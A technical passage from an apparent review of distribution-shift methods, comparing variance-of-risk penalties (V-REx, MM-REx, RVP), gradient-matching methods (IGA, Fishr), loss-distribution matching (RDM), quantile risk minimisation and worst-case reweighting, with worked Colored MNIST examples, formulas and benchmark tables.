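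Krueger and colleagues count this response to covariate shift as an advantage over IRM. The advantage depends on the model being able to reduce the higher loss. If the labels at input 1 are simply noisier, the model can equalise the losses only by predicting worse at input 0.

### The objective and the role of β

At β = 0 the V-REx objective, the average risk plus β times the variance of the risks, is that of ordinary training, provided that the environments are of equal size. As β grows without limit, the variance dominates, and the method selects the lowest-risk model among those with exactly equal risks. (The same paper has a minimax version, which puts negative weights on the lower risks, but its authors found the variance simpler and more stable.)

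The variance is half the average squared gap between pairs of risks. For m environments,

Var(R_1, …, R_m) = (1/2m²) Σ_i Σ_j (R_i − R_j)².

Expanding the square on the right gives the mean of the squared risks minus the square of their mean, which is the usual formula for a variance. With risks of 0.20 and 0.10, the four ordered pairs have squared gaps of 0, 0.01, 0.01 and 0. Their average is 0.005, and half of that is 0.0025. The penalty depends only on differences in risk between environments, so it is the same for risks of 0.90 and 0.80.

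The gradient of the objective shows what happens during training:

(1/m) Σ_e [1 + 2β(R_e − R̄)] ∇R_e,

where R̄ is the average risk. Each environment has a weight that rises with its risk. For the colour rule, the risks are 0.05 above and below their average, so at β = 10 the weights are 2 and 0, and training ignores the easier environment. At β = 40 the weights are 5 and −3. The negative weight means that training raises the loss in the easier environment, which group DRO never does. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that this is counter-intuitive but argue that it can be necessary. When they trained on Colored MNIST with several values of β, β = 100 gave the lowest risk in the worse of the two training environments, so group DRO would have chosen that model. Larger values raised the training risks and made performance more consistent as the link between colour and label changed.

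This gradient also matters in recent work on language models. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same objective, with the model's contexts in place of environments, but argues that the penalty can close a gap by worsening performance in the better context.

### Colored MNIST by hand

Measured by error rate, the colour rule costs 0.15 + 0.0025β under V-REx and the shape rule 0.25, so V-REx switches from colour to shape at β = 40. (In the original paper's form, which adds up the risks, the switch comes at 80.)

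The number 40 has no meaning outside this example. Doubling the loss doubles the average and quadruples the variance, which would halve the threshold. It also assumes that the model must choose one rule or the other. A network can blend them. Suppose it follows colour on a random share p of the pictures and shape on the rest. Its error rates are then 0.25 − 0.05p and 0.25 − 0.15p, and the objective is

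0.25 − 0.10p + 0.0025βp².

This is lowest at p = 20/β, or at p = 1 if β is below 20. The table gives the result for several values of β.

| β | Cheaper of the two pure rules | Share of colour in the best blend | Test error of the best blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | colour | 100% | 0.90 |
| 20 | colour | 100% | 0.90 |
| 40 | equal | 50% | 0.575 |
| 100 | shape | 20% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | shape | 2% | 0.263 |

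At β = 40, where the pure rules tie, the best blend still does worse than chance on the test environment. Colour's share of the blend shrinks steadily as β rises but never reaches zero, just as CoRe's squared penalty never fully removes the weight on style. This may partly explain why experiments with V-REx on this task use very large values of β.

### Coloured digits and simulated robots

For the real task, Krueger and colleagues kept the network and settings from the IRM experiment and replaced only the penalty. V-REx reached a test accuracy of 68.7%, IRM 66.9%, group DRO 22.3% and ordinary training 17.1%. A network trained on greyscale digits, which could not use colour, reached 73.0%, close to the 75% limit for shape alone. V-REx's lead of 1.8 points over IRM is smaller than the uncertainty in IRM's result, which was 2.5 points. V-REx was also much less accurate than ordinary training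 on the training environments, at 71.5% against 87.4%.

The results for V-REx and IRM depend on settings that researchers tuned on the test environment, as the paper indicates. Someone facing a real shift has no test environment to tune on, so the results show that a good setting exists, but not that anyone could find it. On the DomainBed benchmark, which allows tuning on the training environments alone, V-REx had no clear advantage over ordinary training.

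Krueger and colleagues then added covariate shift to the task in three ways, each controlled by a number p:

- **Class imbalance:** p is the share of digits from 0 to 4.
- **Digit imbalance:** p is the share of pictures that show a 1, 2, 6 or 7, with 0 and 5 left out altogether.
- **Colour imbalance:** red and green each come in two versions, and p is the share of the first version.

At p = 0, the training environments did not overlap in the relevant feature. The link between colour and label still differed between the environments, as in the original task. V-REx beat IRM in all three variants when both used the original IRM settings.

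That comparison might have been unfair to IRM, so they also tried 340 random settings for each value of p. With strong imbalance, IRM never beat chance. V-REx beat chance in 4.4% of trials with class imbalance and 23.7% with digit imbalance, both at p = 0.1, and in 2.0% with colour imbalance at p = 0.2. So V-REx can work under a combination of shifts where IRM fails, but randomly chosen settings would usually fail with either method. V-REx also did worse at high values of p, where it more often produced degenerate models that scored higher on the test data than on the training data, as a rule that predicts the opposite of the colour would.

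The tests on simulated robots had a better protocol. The tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies that a program learns to move by trial and error. The program saw a noisy version of the body's state, plus a noise-free copy of one or two of its components. The copy predicted future rewards better, but the researchers multiplied it by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other and by 3 in the test environment. The test shift therefore continued the training shift, as in the argument for V-REx. The researchers tuned the penalties on one task, swinging up a pole on a cart, and used the same settings for other tasks. On walking and on spinning an object with a finger, V-REx outperformed both IRM and ordinary training over ten runs.

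### Equal gradients

Two environments can have the same average loss for different reasons. Suppose a model gives a feature a weight of 0.5, and the ideal weight is 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. With risks of (w − 1)² and w², both environments have a risk of 0.25, so the V-REx penalty is zero. The gradients are −1 and +1: one environment calls for more weight on the feature and the other for less. A penalty on the variance of the gradients detects this disagreement. (In a network, an earlier layer can reduce it by shrinking the feature.)

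Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, derive such a penalty from a theory of when a predictor should be invariant. They prove that a predictor based on an invariant feature has the lowest possible worst-case risk if every environment has a counterpart in which that feature contains all the information about the label. For a photograph of a dog on grass, the counterpart is a photograph of the same dog, in the same light and wind, against a blank background. If every possible environment shows animals in their natural habitat, no such counterpart exists and the background always helps, so a predictor should use it.

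To turn this into an algorithm, they imagine each environment taking one training step from a shared set of weights θ. If the gradients are the same, the resulting models are the same as well, and the prediction does not depend on the environment. Their method, inter-environment gradient alignment (IGA), minimises

average of R_e(θ − α∇R̄(θ)) + λ · trace Var_e(∇R_e(θ)).

The last term is the variance of each weight's gradient across environments, summed over all the network's weights. The α in the first term is the size of one ordinary training step.

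That step matters in their worked example, where X₁ is a cause of Y, with Y = X₁ + noise, and X₂ is an effect, with X₂ = εY + noise. Here ε varies between environments and every noise term has variance 1. The best stable prediction of Y is X₁, but the gradient variance is zero only at 2X₁, which correctly ignores X₂ but is twice as large as it should be. The extra step, with α = 0.5, then brings the prediction back to X₁. At X₁ itself the penalty is 4 · Var(ε), because every environment could still lower its risk by using X₂, each by a different amount. The V-REx penalty at X₁ is zero, since the risk there is 1 in every environment. Equal gradients are therefore not just a stricter form of equal risk, and without the extra step IGA would favour the wrong prediction here.

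On Colored MNIST, Koyama and Yamaguchi report 62.0% accuracy for IGA in the worst environment, against 59.2% for IRM and 17.2% for ordinary training. IGA's lead over IRM is wider on an extended version in which some pictures also contain blue. The label disagrees with the shape 75% of the time when blue is present and 25% of the time when it is absent. The share of blue pictures varies between environments but this relationship does not, so a good predictor should use blue. IGA reached 59.4% and IRM 43.0%, while a predictor that identified every shape correctly but used nothing else would reach only 25%.

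IGA is hard to train with small batches because their gradients are noisy, and the noise inflates the variance between environments. Koyama and Yamaguchi could train good models only by using the whole dataset at every step, which kept them from applying the method to larger image collections.

### Equal gradient variances

An average gradient also hides how much the gradients of individual examples differ within an environment. *Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2021) computes the gradient for each example, takes the variance of these gradients within each environment, and penalises differences in that variance between environments. The penalty is the average of ‖v_e − v‖² over environments, where v_e lists the variance for each weight in environment e and v is the average of these lists.

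In the last layer of a two-class network, this penalty contains a version of V-REx. The gradient with respect to the bias, the constant that the layer adds to its output, is the prediction minus the label. Its average square is the environment's mean squared error, so matching it between environments is V-REx with squared error as the loss. The gradient with respect to the weight on feature k is the same difference times the value of that feature. Matching its average square means matching the errors among examples in which the feature is strong. (Fishr subtracts the mean gradient first, which makes little difference once training has converged.)

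Suppose that half the pictures from each of two hospitals show a metal marker. In one hospital, the squared error is 0.1 on pictures with the marker and 0.3 on the others. In the other hospital, these errors are reversed. Both hospitals have an average error of 0.2, so the V-REx penalty is zero. The Fishr component for the marker is 0.05 in the first hospital and 0.15 in the second, so Fishr penalises the difference even though it cancels out in the averages. This requires no subgroup labels, as long as the network has a feature that marks the subgroups.

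Because of this weighting, Fishr can penalise a difference in how common the marker is, even when the model is equally good everywhere. If the squared error is 0.2 on every picture but 20% of pictures in one hospital have the marker and 60% in the other, the components are 0.04 and 0.12.

Ramé and colleagues also argue that gradient variances approximate curvature, the rate at which the loss rises as the weights move away from a minimum. For an ordinarily trained network on Colored MNIST, the two were almost exactly proportional (cosine similarity above 0.99 in both environments). Equal risks at one setting of the weights don't guarantee equal risks at nearby settings. If the loss has a curvature of 0.1 in environment A and 10 in environment B along some direction, a change in the weights that raises A's risk by 0.01 raises B's by 1. Models with almost the same risk in A can therefore have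 very different risks in B. Ramé and colleagues take this as a sign that the model relies on something specific to an environment. Their argument assumes that the weights are at a minimum in both environments.

The Fishr experiment kept the settings that others had chosen for IRM, including a penalty weight that stays low for 190 passes through the data and then jumps to about 91,000. Fishr reached 71.2% test accuracy on Colored MNIST, V-REx 67.2%, IRM 65.6% and ordinary training 14.0%. Fishr also reduced the squared gap between the two training risks from 0.01 to about 0.000004, although its penalty does not include the risks. The ordinarily trained network got 71.0% of greyscale digits right, so it had learned to recognise shape well enough, but it failed on the coloured test digits because it gave colour more weight than shape.

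Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, found a difference in how these penalties remove a spurious feature. They analyse a small model in which the feature's influence on the prediction is the product of two weights. Let a be the strength of the feature's link to the label, γ its sensitivity to the environment, μ the strength of the usual penalty on large weights and m the curvature of the loss. In idealised form, with λ as the strength of the penalty, the feature's influence after training is

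- (a − √(μ(μ + λγ))) / m, or zero if that is negative, for penalties of IGA's type;
- (a − μ) / (m + λγ) for penalties of Fishr's type.

With a = 0.5, μ = 0.1, γ = 1 and m = 1, the feature's influence is 0.4 without a penalty. IGA's type of penalty removes the feature completely at λ = 2.4. At the same λ, Fishr's type reduces the influence to 0.12, and the influence never reaches zero as λ grows. The share of colour in the V-REx blend above, 20/β, shrinks similarly as β grows.

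Complete removal is useful only if the stable features remain. Under IGA's type of penalty, a feature that is equally predictive but a tenth as sensitive to the environment would remain until λ = 24, so any λ between 2.4 and 24 would remove the more sensitive feature and keep this one. Their experiments with small networks support the predicted pattern. However, Wang, He and Cui note that a finite number of training environments doesn't determine γ without further assumptions.

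### Equal distributions of loss

Two environments with the same average loss can also differ in how that loss is spread across examples. Suppose the loss is 0.3 on every example in one environment, while in another it is 0.1 on 90% of the examples and 2.1 on the remaining 10%. The average is 0.3 in both, so V-REx applies no penalty, even though the model fails badly on a minority of examples in the second environment.

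Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching*, propose matching the whole distribution of losses. They measure the distance between two distributions, P and Q, with the maximum mean discrepancy,

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)],

where a and a′ are losses drawn from P, b and b′ are losses drawn from Q, and k is a similarity score that equals 1 for identical losses and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the distributions are the same, losses from different environments are as similar as losses from the same one, and the expression is zero. With the similarity score that Nguyen and colleagues use, it is zero only in that case. For the two environments above it is about 0.04 if k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2).

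Their method, risk distribution matching (RDM), could compare every environment with the pooled data, but in practice compares only the one with the highest average loss. This is faster, and it was slightly more accurate in their tests. RDM needs fairly large batches, since a few losses give a poor estimate of their distribution. On one collection of photographs and drawings, it worked best with batches of 70 to 100.

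Matching whole loss distributions places stricter requirements on the data as well as on the model. In the same collection, an ordinarily trained model had more widely spread losses on photographs than on art. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this may be because the photographs are harder to learn. If so, a model that relies only on stable features would also have unequal loss distributions, and RDM would penalise it. The same objection applies to V-REx, but its penalty is easier to satisfy because only the average losses have to match.

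The table compares test accuracy on Colored MNIST in two sets of experiments. Nguyen and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from earlier work that used the same network. They started training either from random weights or from a network that had already gone through ordinary training.

| Method | What it equalises | Ramé and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues, random start | Nguyen and colleagues, pretrained start |
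|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | nothing | 14.0% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| IRM | best classifier | 65.6% | 52.5% | 69.7% |
| V-REx | average loss | 67.2% | 55.2% | 71.6% |
| IGA | average gradient | not tested | 50.7% | 57.7% |
| Fishr | variance of gradients | 71.2% | not tested | not tested |
| RDM | distribution of losses | not tested | 56.3% | 72.4% |

The starting point made far more difference to V-REx's results than the choice between V-REx and RDM, and the gap between those two methods is about as large as the variation between runs. Colored MNIST can hardly separate them, because a model that uses only shape has the same average loss, the same spread of losses and the same errors among red and green digits in every environment, and so satisfies V-REx, Fishr and RDM alike. Stability between runs may be a better reason to choose one over another. *Moment Alignment* (2025), which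 matches both gradients and curvature, found that V-REx was more accurate on this task than its own method, but V-REx had an uncertainty of 4.6 points, compared with 0.9 for its own.

The finer penalties matter more when the informative examples are rare. If a spurious feature agrees with the label 99.9% of the time, the few examples that contradict it barely affect an environment's average loss or gradient. *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning Under Mixed Shifts* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives difficult examples more weight within each environment before comparing environments with a penalty derived from IRM. In an artificial task, a spurious feature agreed with the label 99.9% and 90% of the time in the training environments, and 20% and 0.1% in the test environments. Applying the new weights only to the prediction loss gave 60.5% worst-group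 accuracy, and applying them to the penalty as well raised this to 68.4%.

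## The case for reading the penalty as worst-case optimisation

A variance penalty can also be justified without any claim about which features are stable. Up to a limit, the average loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation equals the highest average loss that slightly reweighting the training data can produce. A model that scores low on this objective is therefore guaranteed a low average loss under every milder reweighting, whether it relies on the cow or the grass.

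### Reweighting examples

Suppose that a model has losses z_1, …, z_n on n training examples, with mean z̄ and standard deviation s. Ordinary training gives every example the weight 1/n. Now let an adversary choose other weights p_i, which cannot be negative, must add up to 1, and must satisfy

(1/n) Σ_i (n·p_i − 1)² ≤ c².

The left side is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The number c is the typical relative change in a weight, so with c = 0.1 the adversary can raise or lower weights by about 10%.

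Duchi and Namkoong derive the worst case in a few lines. The changes in weight add up to zero, so the adversary's average loss is

z̄ + Σ_i (p_i − 1/n)(z_i − z̄).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the product of the lengths of the two lists. The list of weight changes has a length of at most c/√n, and the list of loss deviations has length s√n. The adversary's average is therefore at most z̄ + c·s. To reach that value, the adversary changes each weight in proportion to how far the example's loss lies from the mean:

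p_i = (1/n)(1 + c(z_i − z̄)/s).

In the earlier example, where the four losses are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, setting c = 0.5 gives them weights of 0.08, 0.19, 0.31 and 0.42, which raises the average loss from 0.4 to 0.51.

If c exceeds about 0.75 here, the formula gives the easiest example a negative weight, which is not allowed, and the true worst case is less than z̄ + c·s. Duchi and Namkoong prove that the gap is at most M·c² when the losses have range M. They set c = √(2ρ/n), where the constant ρ determines the confidence level, so the gap is tiny for large samples.

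The reweighted loss avoids the penalty's local minima because the maximum of convex functions is convex. Duchi and Namkoong give the example of the loss |θ − X|, where X takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability. Its standard deviation has several local minima and stays at 1.41 for every θ above 2, however far θ is from the data. In their classification experiments, the reweighted loss improved performance on rare classes and slightly reduced it on common ones. It was less efficient than ordinary training on textbook problems where the model already had the correct form.

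### Negative weights

The adversary can reweight environments in the same way, but there are usually only a few, and the shifts that matter are large. Group DRO cannot represent an environment worse than any in training, because that requires some negative weights.

The earlier formula for the test risk in Colored MNIST can be written as 8R_80 − 7R_90. The weights add up to 1, like those of a mixture.

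The minimax version of risk extrapolation, MM-REx, which Krueger and colleagues proposed alongside V-REx in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, lets the adversary choose any weights that add up to 1, provided that none is below −γ. The best choice is easy to find. Taking weight away from an environment and giving it to the one with the highest risk always raises the total, so every other environment gets −γ and the worst gets 1 + (m − 1)γ. The objective becomes

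max R_e + mγ(max R_e − R̄),

where R̄ is the average of the m risks. At γ = 0 this is group DRO. As γ grows without limit, only models with equal risks keep the objective finite.

On Colored MNIST, the colour rule (risks 0.20 and 0.10) and the shape rule (0.25 in both environments) tie at γ = 0.5. The adversary's weights are then 1.5 and −0.5, which correspond to an environment where colour agrees with the label 75% of the time and is therefore as accurate as shape. This gives the threshold a plain meaning, which the equivalent V-REx threshold, β = 40, lacks.

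Krueger and colleagues also give a case without any spurious feature, illustrated here with added numbers. A model must guess whether each item is costly or cheap. Missing a costly item has a loss of 3 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. The share of costly items is 10% in one training environment and 20% in the other, so always guessing "cheap" has risks of 0.3 and 0.6. Ordinary training and group DRO both choose this rule, which has a risk of 3 if every item is costly. A model that guesses "cheap" at random a quarter of the time has a risk of 0.75 whatever the share. MM-REx chooses that model once γ exceeds 0.5, which lets the adversary raise the share above 25%. No model has a lower worst-case risk over all possible shares, but always guessing "cheap" has a lower risk if the share stays between 10% and 20%.

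Some of the adversary's choices may also be impossible. In another of their examples, four training environments differ in how often two yes-or-no features are present. The first is present 40% or 60% of the time, and the second 10% or 90%. With γ = 0.5, one of the extrapolated environments has the second feature present with probability −0.7. Guarding against that environment can make the model worse and has no benefit, because the environment cannot occur.

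### From the worst case to the standard deviation

Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, combine negative weights with the limit on distance. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument does not depend on the sign of the weights, so for every set of weights within distance c of uniform,

weighted risk ≤ R̄ + c · SD(R_1, …, R_m).

In their notation the squared distance is ρ/m, so c = √(ρ/m). Duchi and Namkoong's formula has an extra 2 because they put a factor of ½ in the divergence. Equality holds if the adversary may use weights as negative as the formula requires. The method, risk variance penalisation (RVP), minimises the right side and differs from V-REx only in using the standard deviation rather than the variance.

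Suppose three environments have risks of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.216. The table shows the adversary's best weights for several multipliers and what an adversary restricted to non-negative weights could achieve.

| Multiplier c | Worst-case weights | Mean + c · SD | Worst case without negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
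| 0.5 | 0.18, 0.26, 0.56 | 0.508 | 0.508 |
| 1 | 0.02, 0.18, 0.80 | 0.616 | 0.616 |
| 2 | −0.28, 0.02, 1.26 | 0.832 | 0.700 |

Up to c = 1.08, the objective is the risk on an actual mixture of the three environments. Above that, the first weight is negative. At c = 2, the objective is higher than the risk in the worst environment, so it corresponds to conditions worse than any in the training data.

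Xie and colleagues call RVP and MM-REx equivalent. This is true with two environments, where MM-REx is the mean plus (1 + 2γ) standard deviations. With three or more, each model has a multiplier that makes the two objectives equal, but that multiplier depends on the model's risks. Suppose a second model has risks of 0.1, 0.55 and 0.55. Its mean is the same as that of the model above and its standard deviation is almost the same (0.212 against 0.216), so RVP hardly distinguishes the two. With γ = 1, however, MM-REx is 1.6 for the first model and 1.0 for the second. The difference arises because MM-REx mainly penalises an unusually bad environment, while the standard deviation counts an unusually good one nearly as heavily.

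### Standard deviation or variance

The worst-case argument leads to a penalty on the standard deviation, which is in the same units as the loss. Rescaling the loss therefore leaves the best model unchanged, unlike with V-REx.

The two penalties also behave differently near equality. Take the earlier blend of rules for Colored MNIST, which follows colour on a share p of the pictures. Its risks have a standard deviation of 0.05p, so the RVP objective is

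0.25 + (0.05c − 0.10)p,

which is a straight line in p. For c below 2 the best share of colour is 100%, and for c above 2 it is zero. The best blend under V-REx, by contrast, keeps a share of 20/β. A small change in the V-REx penalty has the same effect as a change in the standard deviation with multiplier 2β · SD, so the pressure towards equality fades as the risks converge. At the V-REx solution, the standard deviation is 1/β and the multiplier has fallen to exactly 2.

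The fading helps with optimisation, however. Suppose the two risks are 0.31 and 0.30. At c = 2, RVP gives them weights of 1.5 and −0.5, which swap if the next training step reverses the order of the risks. V-REx with β = 40 gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3, which approach equality as the gap closes. Krueger and colleagues suggest this smoothness as a probable reason why V-REx did better than MM-REx on Colored MNIST. MM-REx reached 66.1%, 2.6 points less than V-REx, which is a modest difference given uncertainties of 1.5 and 0.9 points.

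Xie and colleagues propose a rule for choosing the multiplier c. If the m training environments are random draws from a larger population and m is large, the population's average risk is below R̄ + c · SD with probability Φ(c√m), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 97.5% confidence, c should be 1.96/√m, or 1.13 with three environments. But three environments are far too few for this approximation. If the risks are normally distributed, the real confidence is about 87% after the usual small-sample correction, and 97.5% would need a multiplier of about 3. The penalty also shrinks as the number of environments grows, because the rule protects only against an unlucky sample of environments, not against a new environment unlike the others.

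They tested the rule on PACS and VLCS, image collections with four environments each, training on three and recording the lowest accuracy on any of the four. On PACS, RVP beat ordinary training in all four splits, by 0.3 to 1.4 points, but accuracy varied from run to run by up to 2.4 points. On VLCS the differences ranged from −0.3 to +0.5 points. These figures are the best each run reached during training, which can't be identified without the test data. With a multiplier of 100, RVP scored 1 to 4 points below ordinary training on PACS.

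The average risk has to stay in the objective. In another experiment on Colored MNIST, Xie and colleagues trained networks to keep the two training risks equal across a range of levels, but not to make them low. The networks did not use shape at all. Their best accuracy hardly changed when the researchers made the labels independent of shape, and within a single run the network first learned to predict the label that matched the colour and later the opposite label.

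### Reading the multiplier as a quantile

With c = 2 the objective for the three risks was 0.832, and the adversary needed a negative weight to reach it. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, offer a way to understand such a number without negative weights. They treat environments, such as hospitals, as random draws from a population. A model's risk in the next environment is then random, and they minimise its α-quantile, the level it stays below with probability α. At α = 0.5 the method optimises for a typical environment, and at α = 1 for the worst possible one.

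If the risks follow a normal distribution, the α-quantile is the mean plus a fixed number of standard deviations (1.28 for α = 0.9 and 2.33 for α = 0.99), which is again the RVP objective. A value of 0.832 estimates the risk level that about 98% of environments would not exceed. It can be higher than 0.7 because three environments are unlikely to include the worst one. The multiplier doesn't shrink with more environments, because the quantile describes the risk in a single new environment, not the average risk.

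When the risks may not be normally distributed, Eastwood and colleagues place a small bell curve over each training risk and add the curves up. The resulting distribution extends beyond the highest training risk, by an amount that depends on the width of the curves. Without this smoothing, the distribution would give no probability to a future environment worse than the worst in training. For a linear model, under conditions that include equal noise in every environment, Eastwood and colleagues prove that the solution approaches the causal predictor as α approaches 1.

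Their best evidence comes from iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs taken by automatic cameras, with each camera treated as an environment. The task is to identify 182 species, with 243 cameras for training and 48 others for testing. The table gives the risk on the test cameras.

| Training method | Mean | 90% quantile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
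| Group DRO | 1.73 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile, α = 0.5 | 1.11 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| Quantile, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Group DRO performed worse than ordinary training even on the worst test camera, although it minimises the worst training risk. The quantile method improved the mean as well as the tail, which its theory does not predict. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or that the test cameras may be harder than cameras drawn at random from the same population.

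The second large test is less convincing. On a molecule dataset with 44,930 training environments, the quantile method with α = 0.99 reduced the highest test risk from 16.04 under ordinary training to 7.16, with nearly the same mean. But each environment contains 3.6 molecules on average, so an extreme risk may reflect one or two odd molecules. At the 90% quantile, the risk fell only from 0.13 to 0.11. The published quantiles for IRM and group DRO on the molecules are identical to those for the cameras, so only the comparison with ordinary training is informative.

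On five smaller benchmarks with four or six environments each, the quantile method's average accuracy was 64.1%, against 63.3% for ordinary training. Eastwood and colleagues argue that averages hide the benefit of robust methods, which lies in the tail. That is reasonable, but four environments are too few to measure a tail, and a quantile estimated from three risks depends mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that with few environments α still controls how cautious the model is but loses its precise meaning.

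### Repeated shifts

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, doubt that optimising for extrapolated environments beats ordinary training in general. They first criticise the one-shot problem, in which Group DRO's adversary gains nothing by mixing environments and MM-REx likewise reduces to a choice among m fixed weightings. They find it unclear what such an objective means, and it does not capture the intuition that extrapolation should be harder than interpolation.

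They therefore study a game with many rounds. In each round the learner chooses a model, an adversary chooses weights on a fixed set of environments, and the learner's loss is the weighted risk. After T rounds, the learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round goes to zero.

With non-negative weights, regret grows at least as fast as log T for any learner. Ordinary training on all the environments seen so far achieves that rate, so no method can have a better one, even if it is designed with full knowledge of the environments that the adversary can mix. The proof requires losses that curve upwards everywhere by at least a minimum amount, so it doesn't cover deep networks.

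If the adversary may use negative weights, no algorithm can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than T. The proof uses a model with one parameter β and two environments. With a limit of γ = 1, their risks are β² and β⁴ + β²/2. Weights of 2 and −1 turn these into

1.5β² − β⁴,

which is −10 at β = 2. A learner who stays between −1 and 1 misses these negative losses. If the learner moves outside that range, the adversary plays the first environment alone, where the loss is then at least 1. Either way regret grows in proportion to T.

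No real environment could have a risk of −10, since an average of non-negative losses is never negative. The proof therefore lets the adversary use environments that cannot exist, and it does not establish how hard the game is when every weighting must describe a possible environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that some weightings are not distributions, and suggest that a useful model of extrapolation may need further assumptions.

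Against a weaker adversary, who must fix all the weights before the game starts, slow regret growth is possible but NP-hard to achieve, so an efficient algorithm would also solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. Even with unlimited computation, regret must grow at least as fast as √T. An earlier algorithm achieves this rate by adding random noise to the objective of ordinary training. For 10,000 rounds, √T is 100 and log T is about 9, ignoring constants. Extrapolation is thus much harder to compute than interpolation but needs only moderately more experience.

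These results do not show that ordinary training would match V-REx on a single new environment. On Colored MNIST, a learner that follows colour has an error of 0.90 when it first encounters the reversed environment, and adapts after seeing the labels. One such round hardly matters in a long game, but V-REx is designed to prevent it. Rosenfeld and colleagues present their analysis as a supplement to the one-shot view, which they consider appropriate where a single mistake could be fatal.

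### Solving the problem with negative weights

There is a more encouraging result on computation for a special case. *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studies the MM-REx objective for linear models with squared error, under the name negative weight distributionally robust optimisation (NegDRO). Each environment's risk is a bowl-shaped function of the model's coefficients. Subtracting one such function from another can give a function that isn't bowl-shaped, so a method that follows the slope downhill may stop at a point that isn't the best.

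Wang and colleagues prove that this does not happen under two conditions. First, the environments must arise from additive interventions, in which each environment adds its own random disturbance to the inputs while the equations linking the variables and the size of the noise in the outcome stay the same. Second, the environments must differ enough that only one linear model has equal risks in all of them. Every point where the slope is zero is then a global optimum, and that optimum approaches the true causal coefficients as γ grows.

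One of their examples shows what γ does. X₁ has variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise of variance 1, and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance σ², where σ² varies between environments. The predictor b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ has the risk

(1 − b₂)² + σ²[(1 − b₁ − b₂)² + b₂²].

The risk is the same for every σ² only if the bracket is zero, which requires b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0, the causal predictor. If σ² is 1 and 2 in the two training environments, the NegDRO objective is exactly the risk in an environment where σ² = 2 + γ. The best weight on X₂ is then 1/(3 + γ), which is a third at γ = 0 (group DRO) and a tenth at γ = 7. Here the adversary's environments are all ones that could exist, and γ is the extra disturbance to guard against. If the noise in Y also varied between environments, the causal predictor's risk would vary too.

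Two environments can be enough, regardless of the number of inputs. The method also tolerates hidden variables that affect both the inputs and the outcome. It doesn't need to search over subsets of the inputs, whereas invariant causal prediction took over half an hour with 25 inputs in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

The worst-case objective can be stated without causal assumptions, but their proof that gradient descent solves it relies on such assumptions. The proof also covers only linear models, so it provides little evidence about the deep networks for which Krueger and colleagues designed their penalties.

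Three of the four NegDRO researchers have since returned to non-negative weights in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which assumes that unlabelled inputs from the new environment are available. The adversary can mix only the input-label relations found in the training environments, and the inputs keep the new environment's distribution. The problem is convex for linear classifiers, and an efficient algorithm solves it.

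They also find that estimates from such a worst-case problem need not follow a normal distribution even in large samples, so standard confidence intervals can fail. This can happen when one environment differs sharply from the rest and takes almost all the weight, or when environments are so similar that the data barely determine the weights. They construct valid intervals by solving the problem repeatedly with slightly perturbed estimates. A standard-deviation penalty probably faces a version of the second problem, because it pushes the risks together. Once the risks are as close as 0.30 and 0.31, sampling noise can determine which environment gets the weight of 1.5 and which gets −0.5.

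## The case that ordinary training does as well

The arguments for variance penalties all imply that they should outperform ordinary training when the environment changes, and on Colored MNIST V-REx did so by about 50 points. Sceptics hold that this advantage disappears on realistic data when every method has the same network, the same amount of tuning and no access to the test environment. Their main evidence comes from DomainBed, a test suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz presented in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Lopez-Paz had helped invent IRM the year before, so the suite did not come from an opponent of the approach.

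### DomainBed

DomainBed has seven image datasets, each divided into environments. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST are artificial, and the environments in Rotated MNIST show handwritten digits turned by different angles. The other five are PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and DomainNet. PACS is typical, and its environments are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Each test trains a model on all but one environment and measures its accuracy on the held-out one. The score for a dataset is the average over all choices of held-out environment.

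The first release compared nine methods, including ordinary training, IRM and group DRO, but not V-REx or CoRe. For each method and held-out environment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained networks with 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the weight of the penalty. They ran the study three times with new random choices, so the error bars include the variation from random tuning. In total they trained 45,900 networks.

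Someone then has to choose one network out of the 20. DomainBed has three rules for this:

- Set aside a fifth of the data from each training environment and choose the network that is most accurate on it. This assumes that the test environment resembles the training environments.
- Leave out one training environment at a time, choose the settings that do best on the environments left out, and retrain on all of them. This assumes that the training and test environments are random draws from one population.
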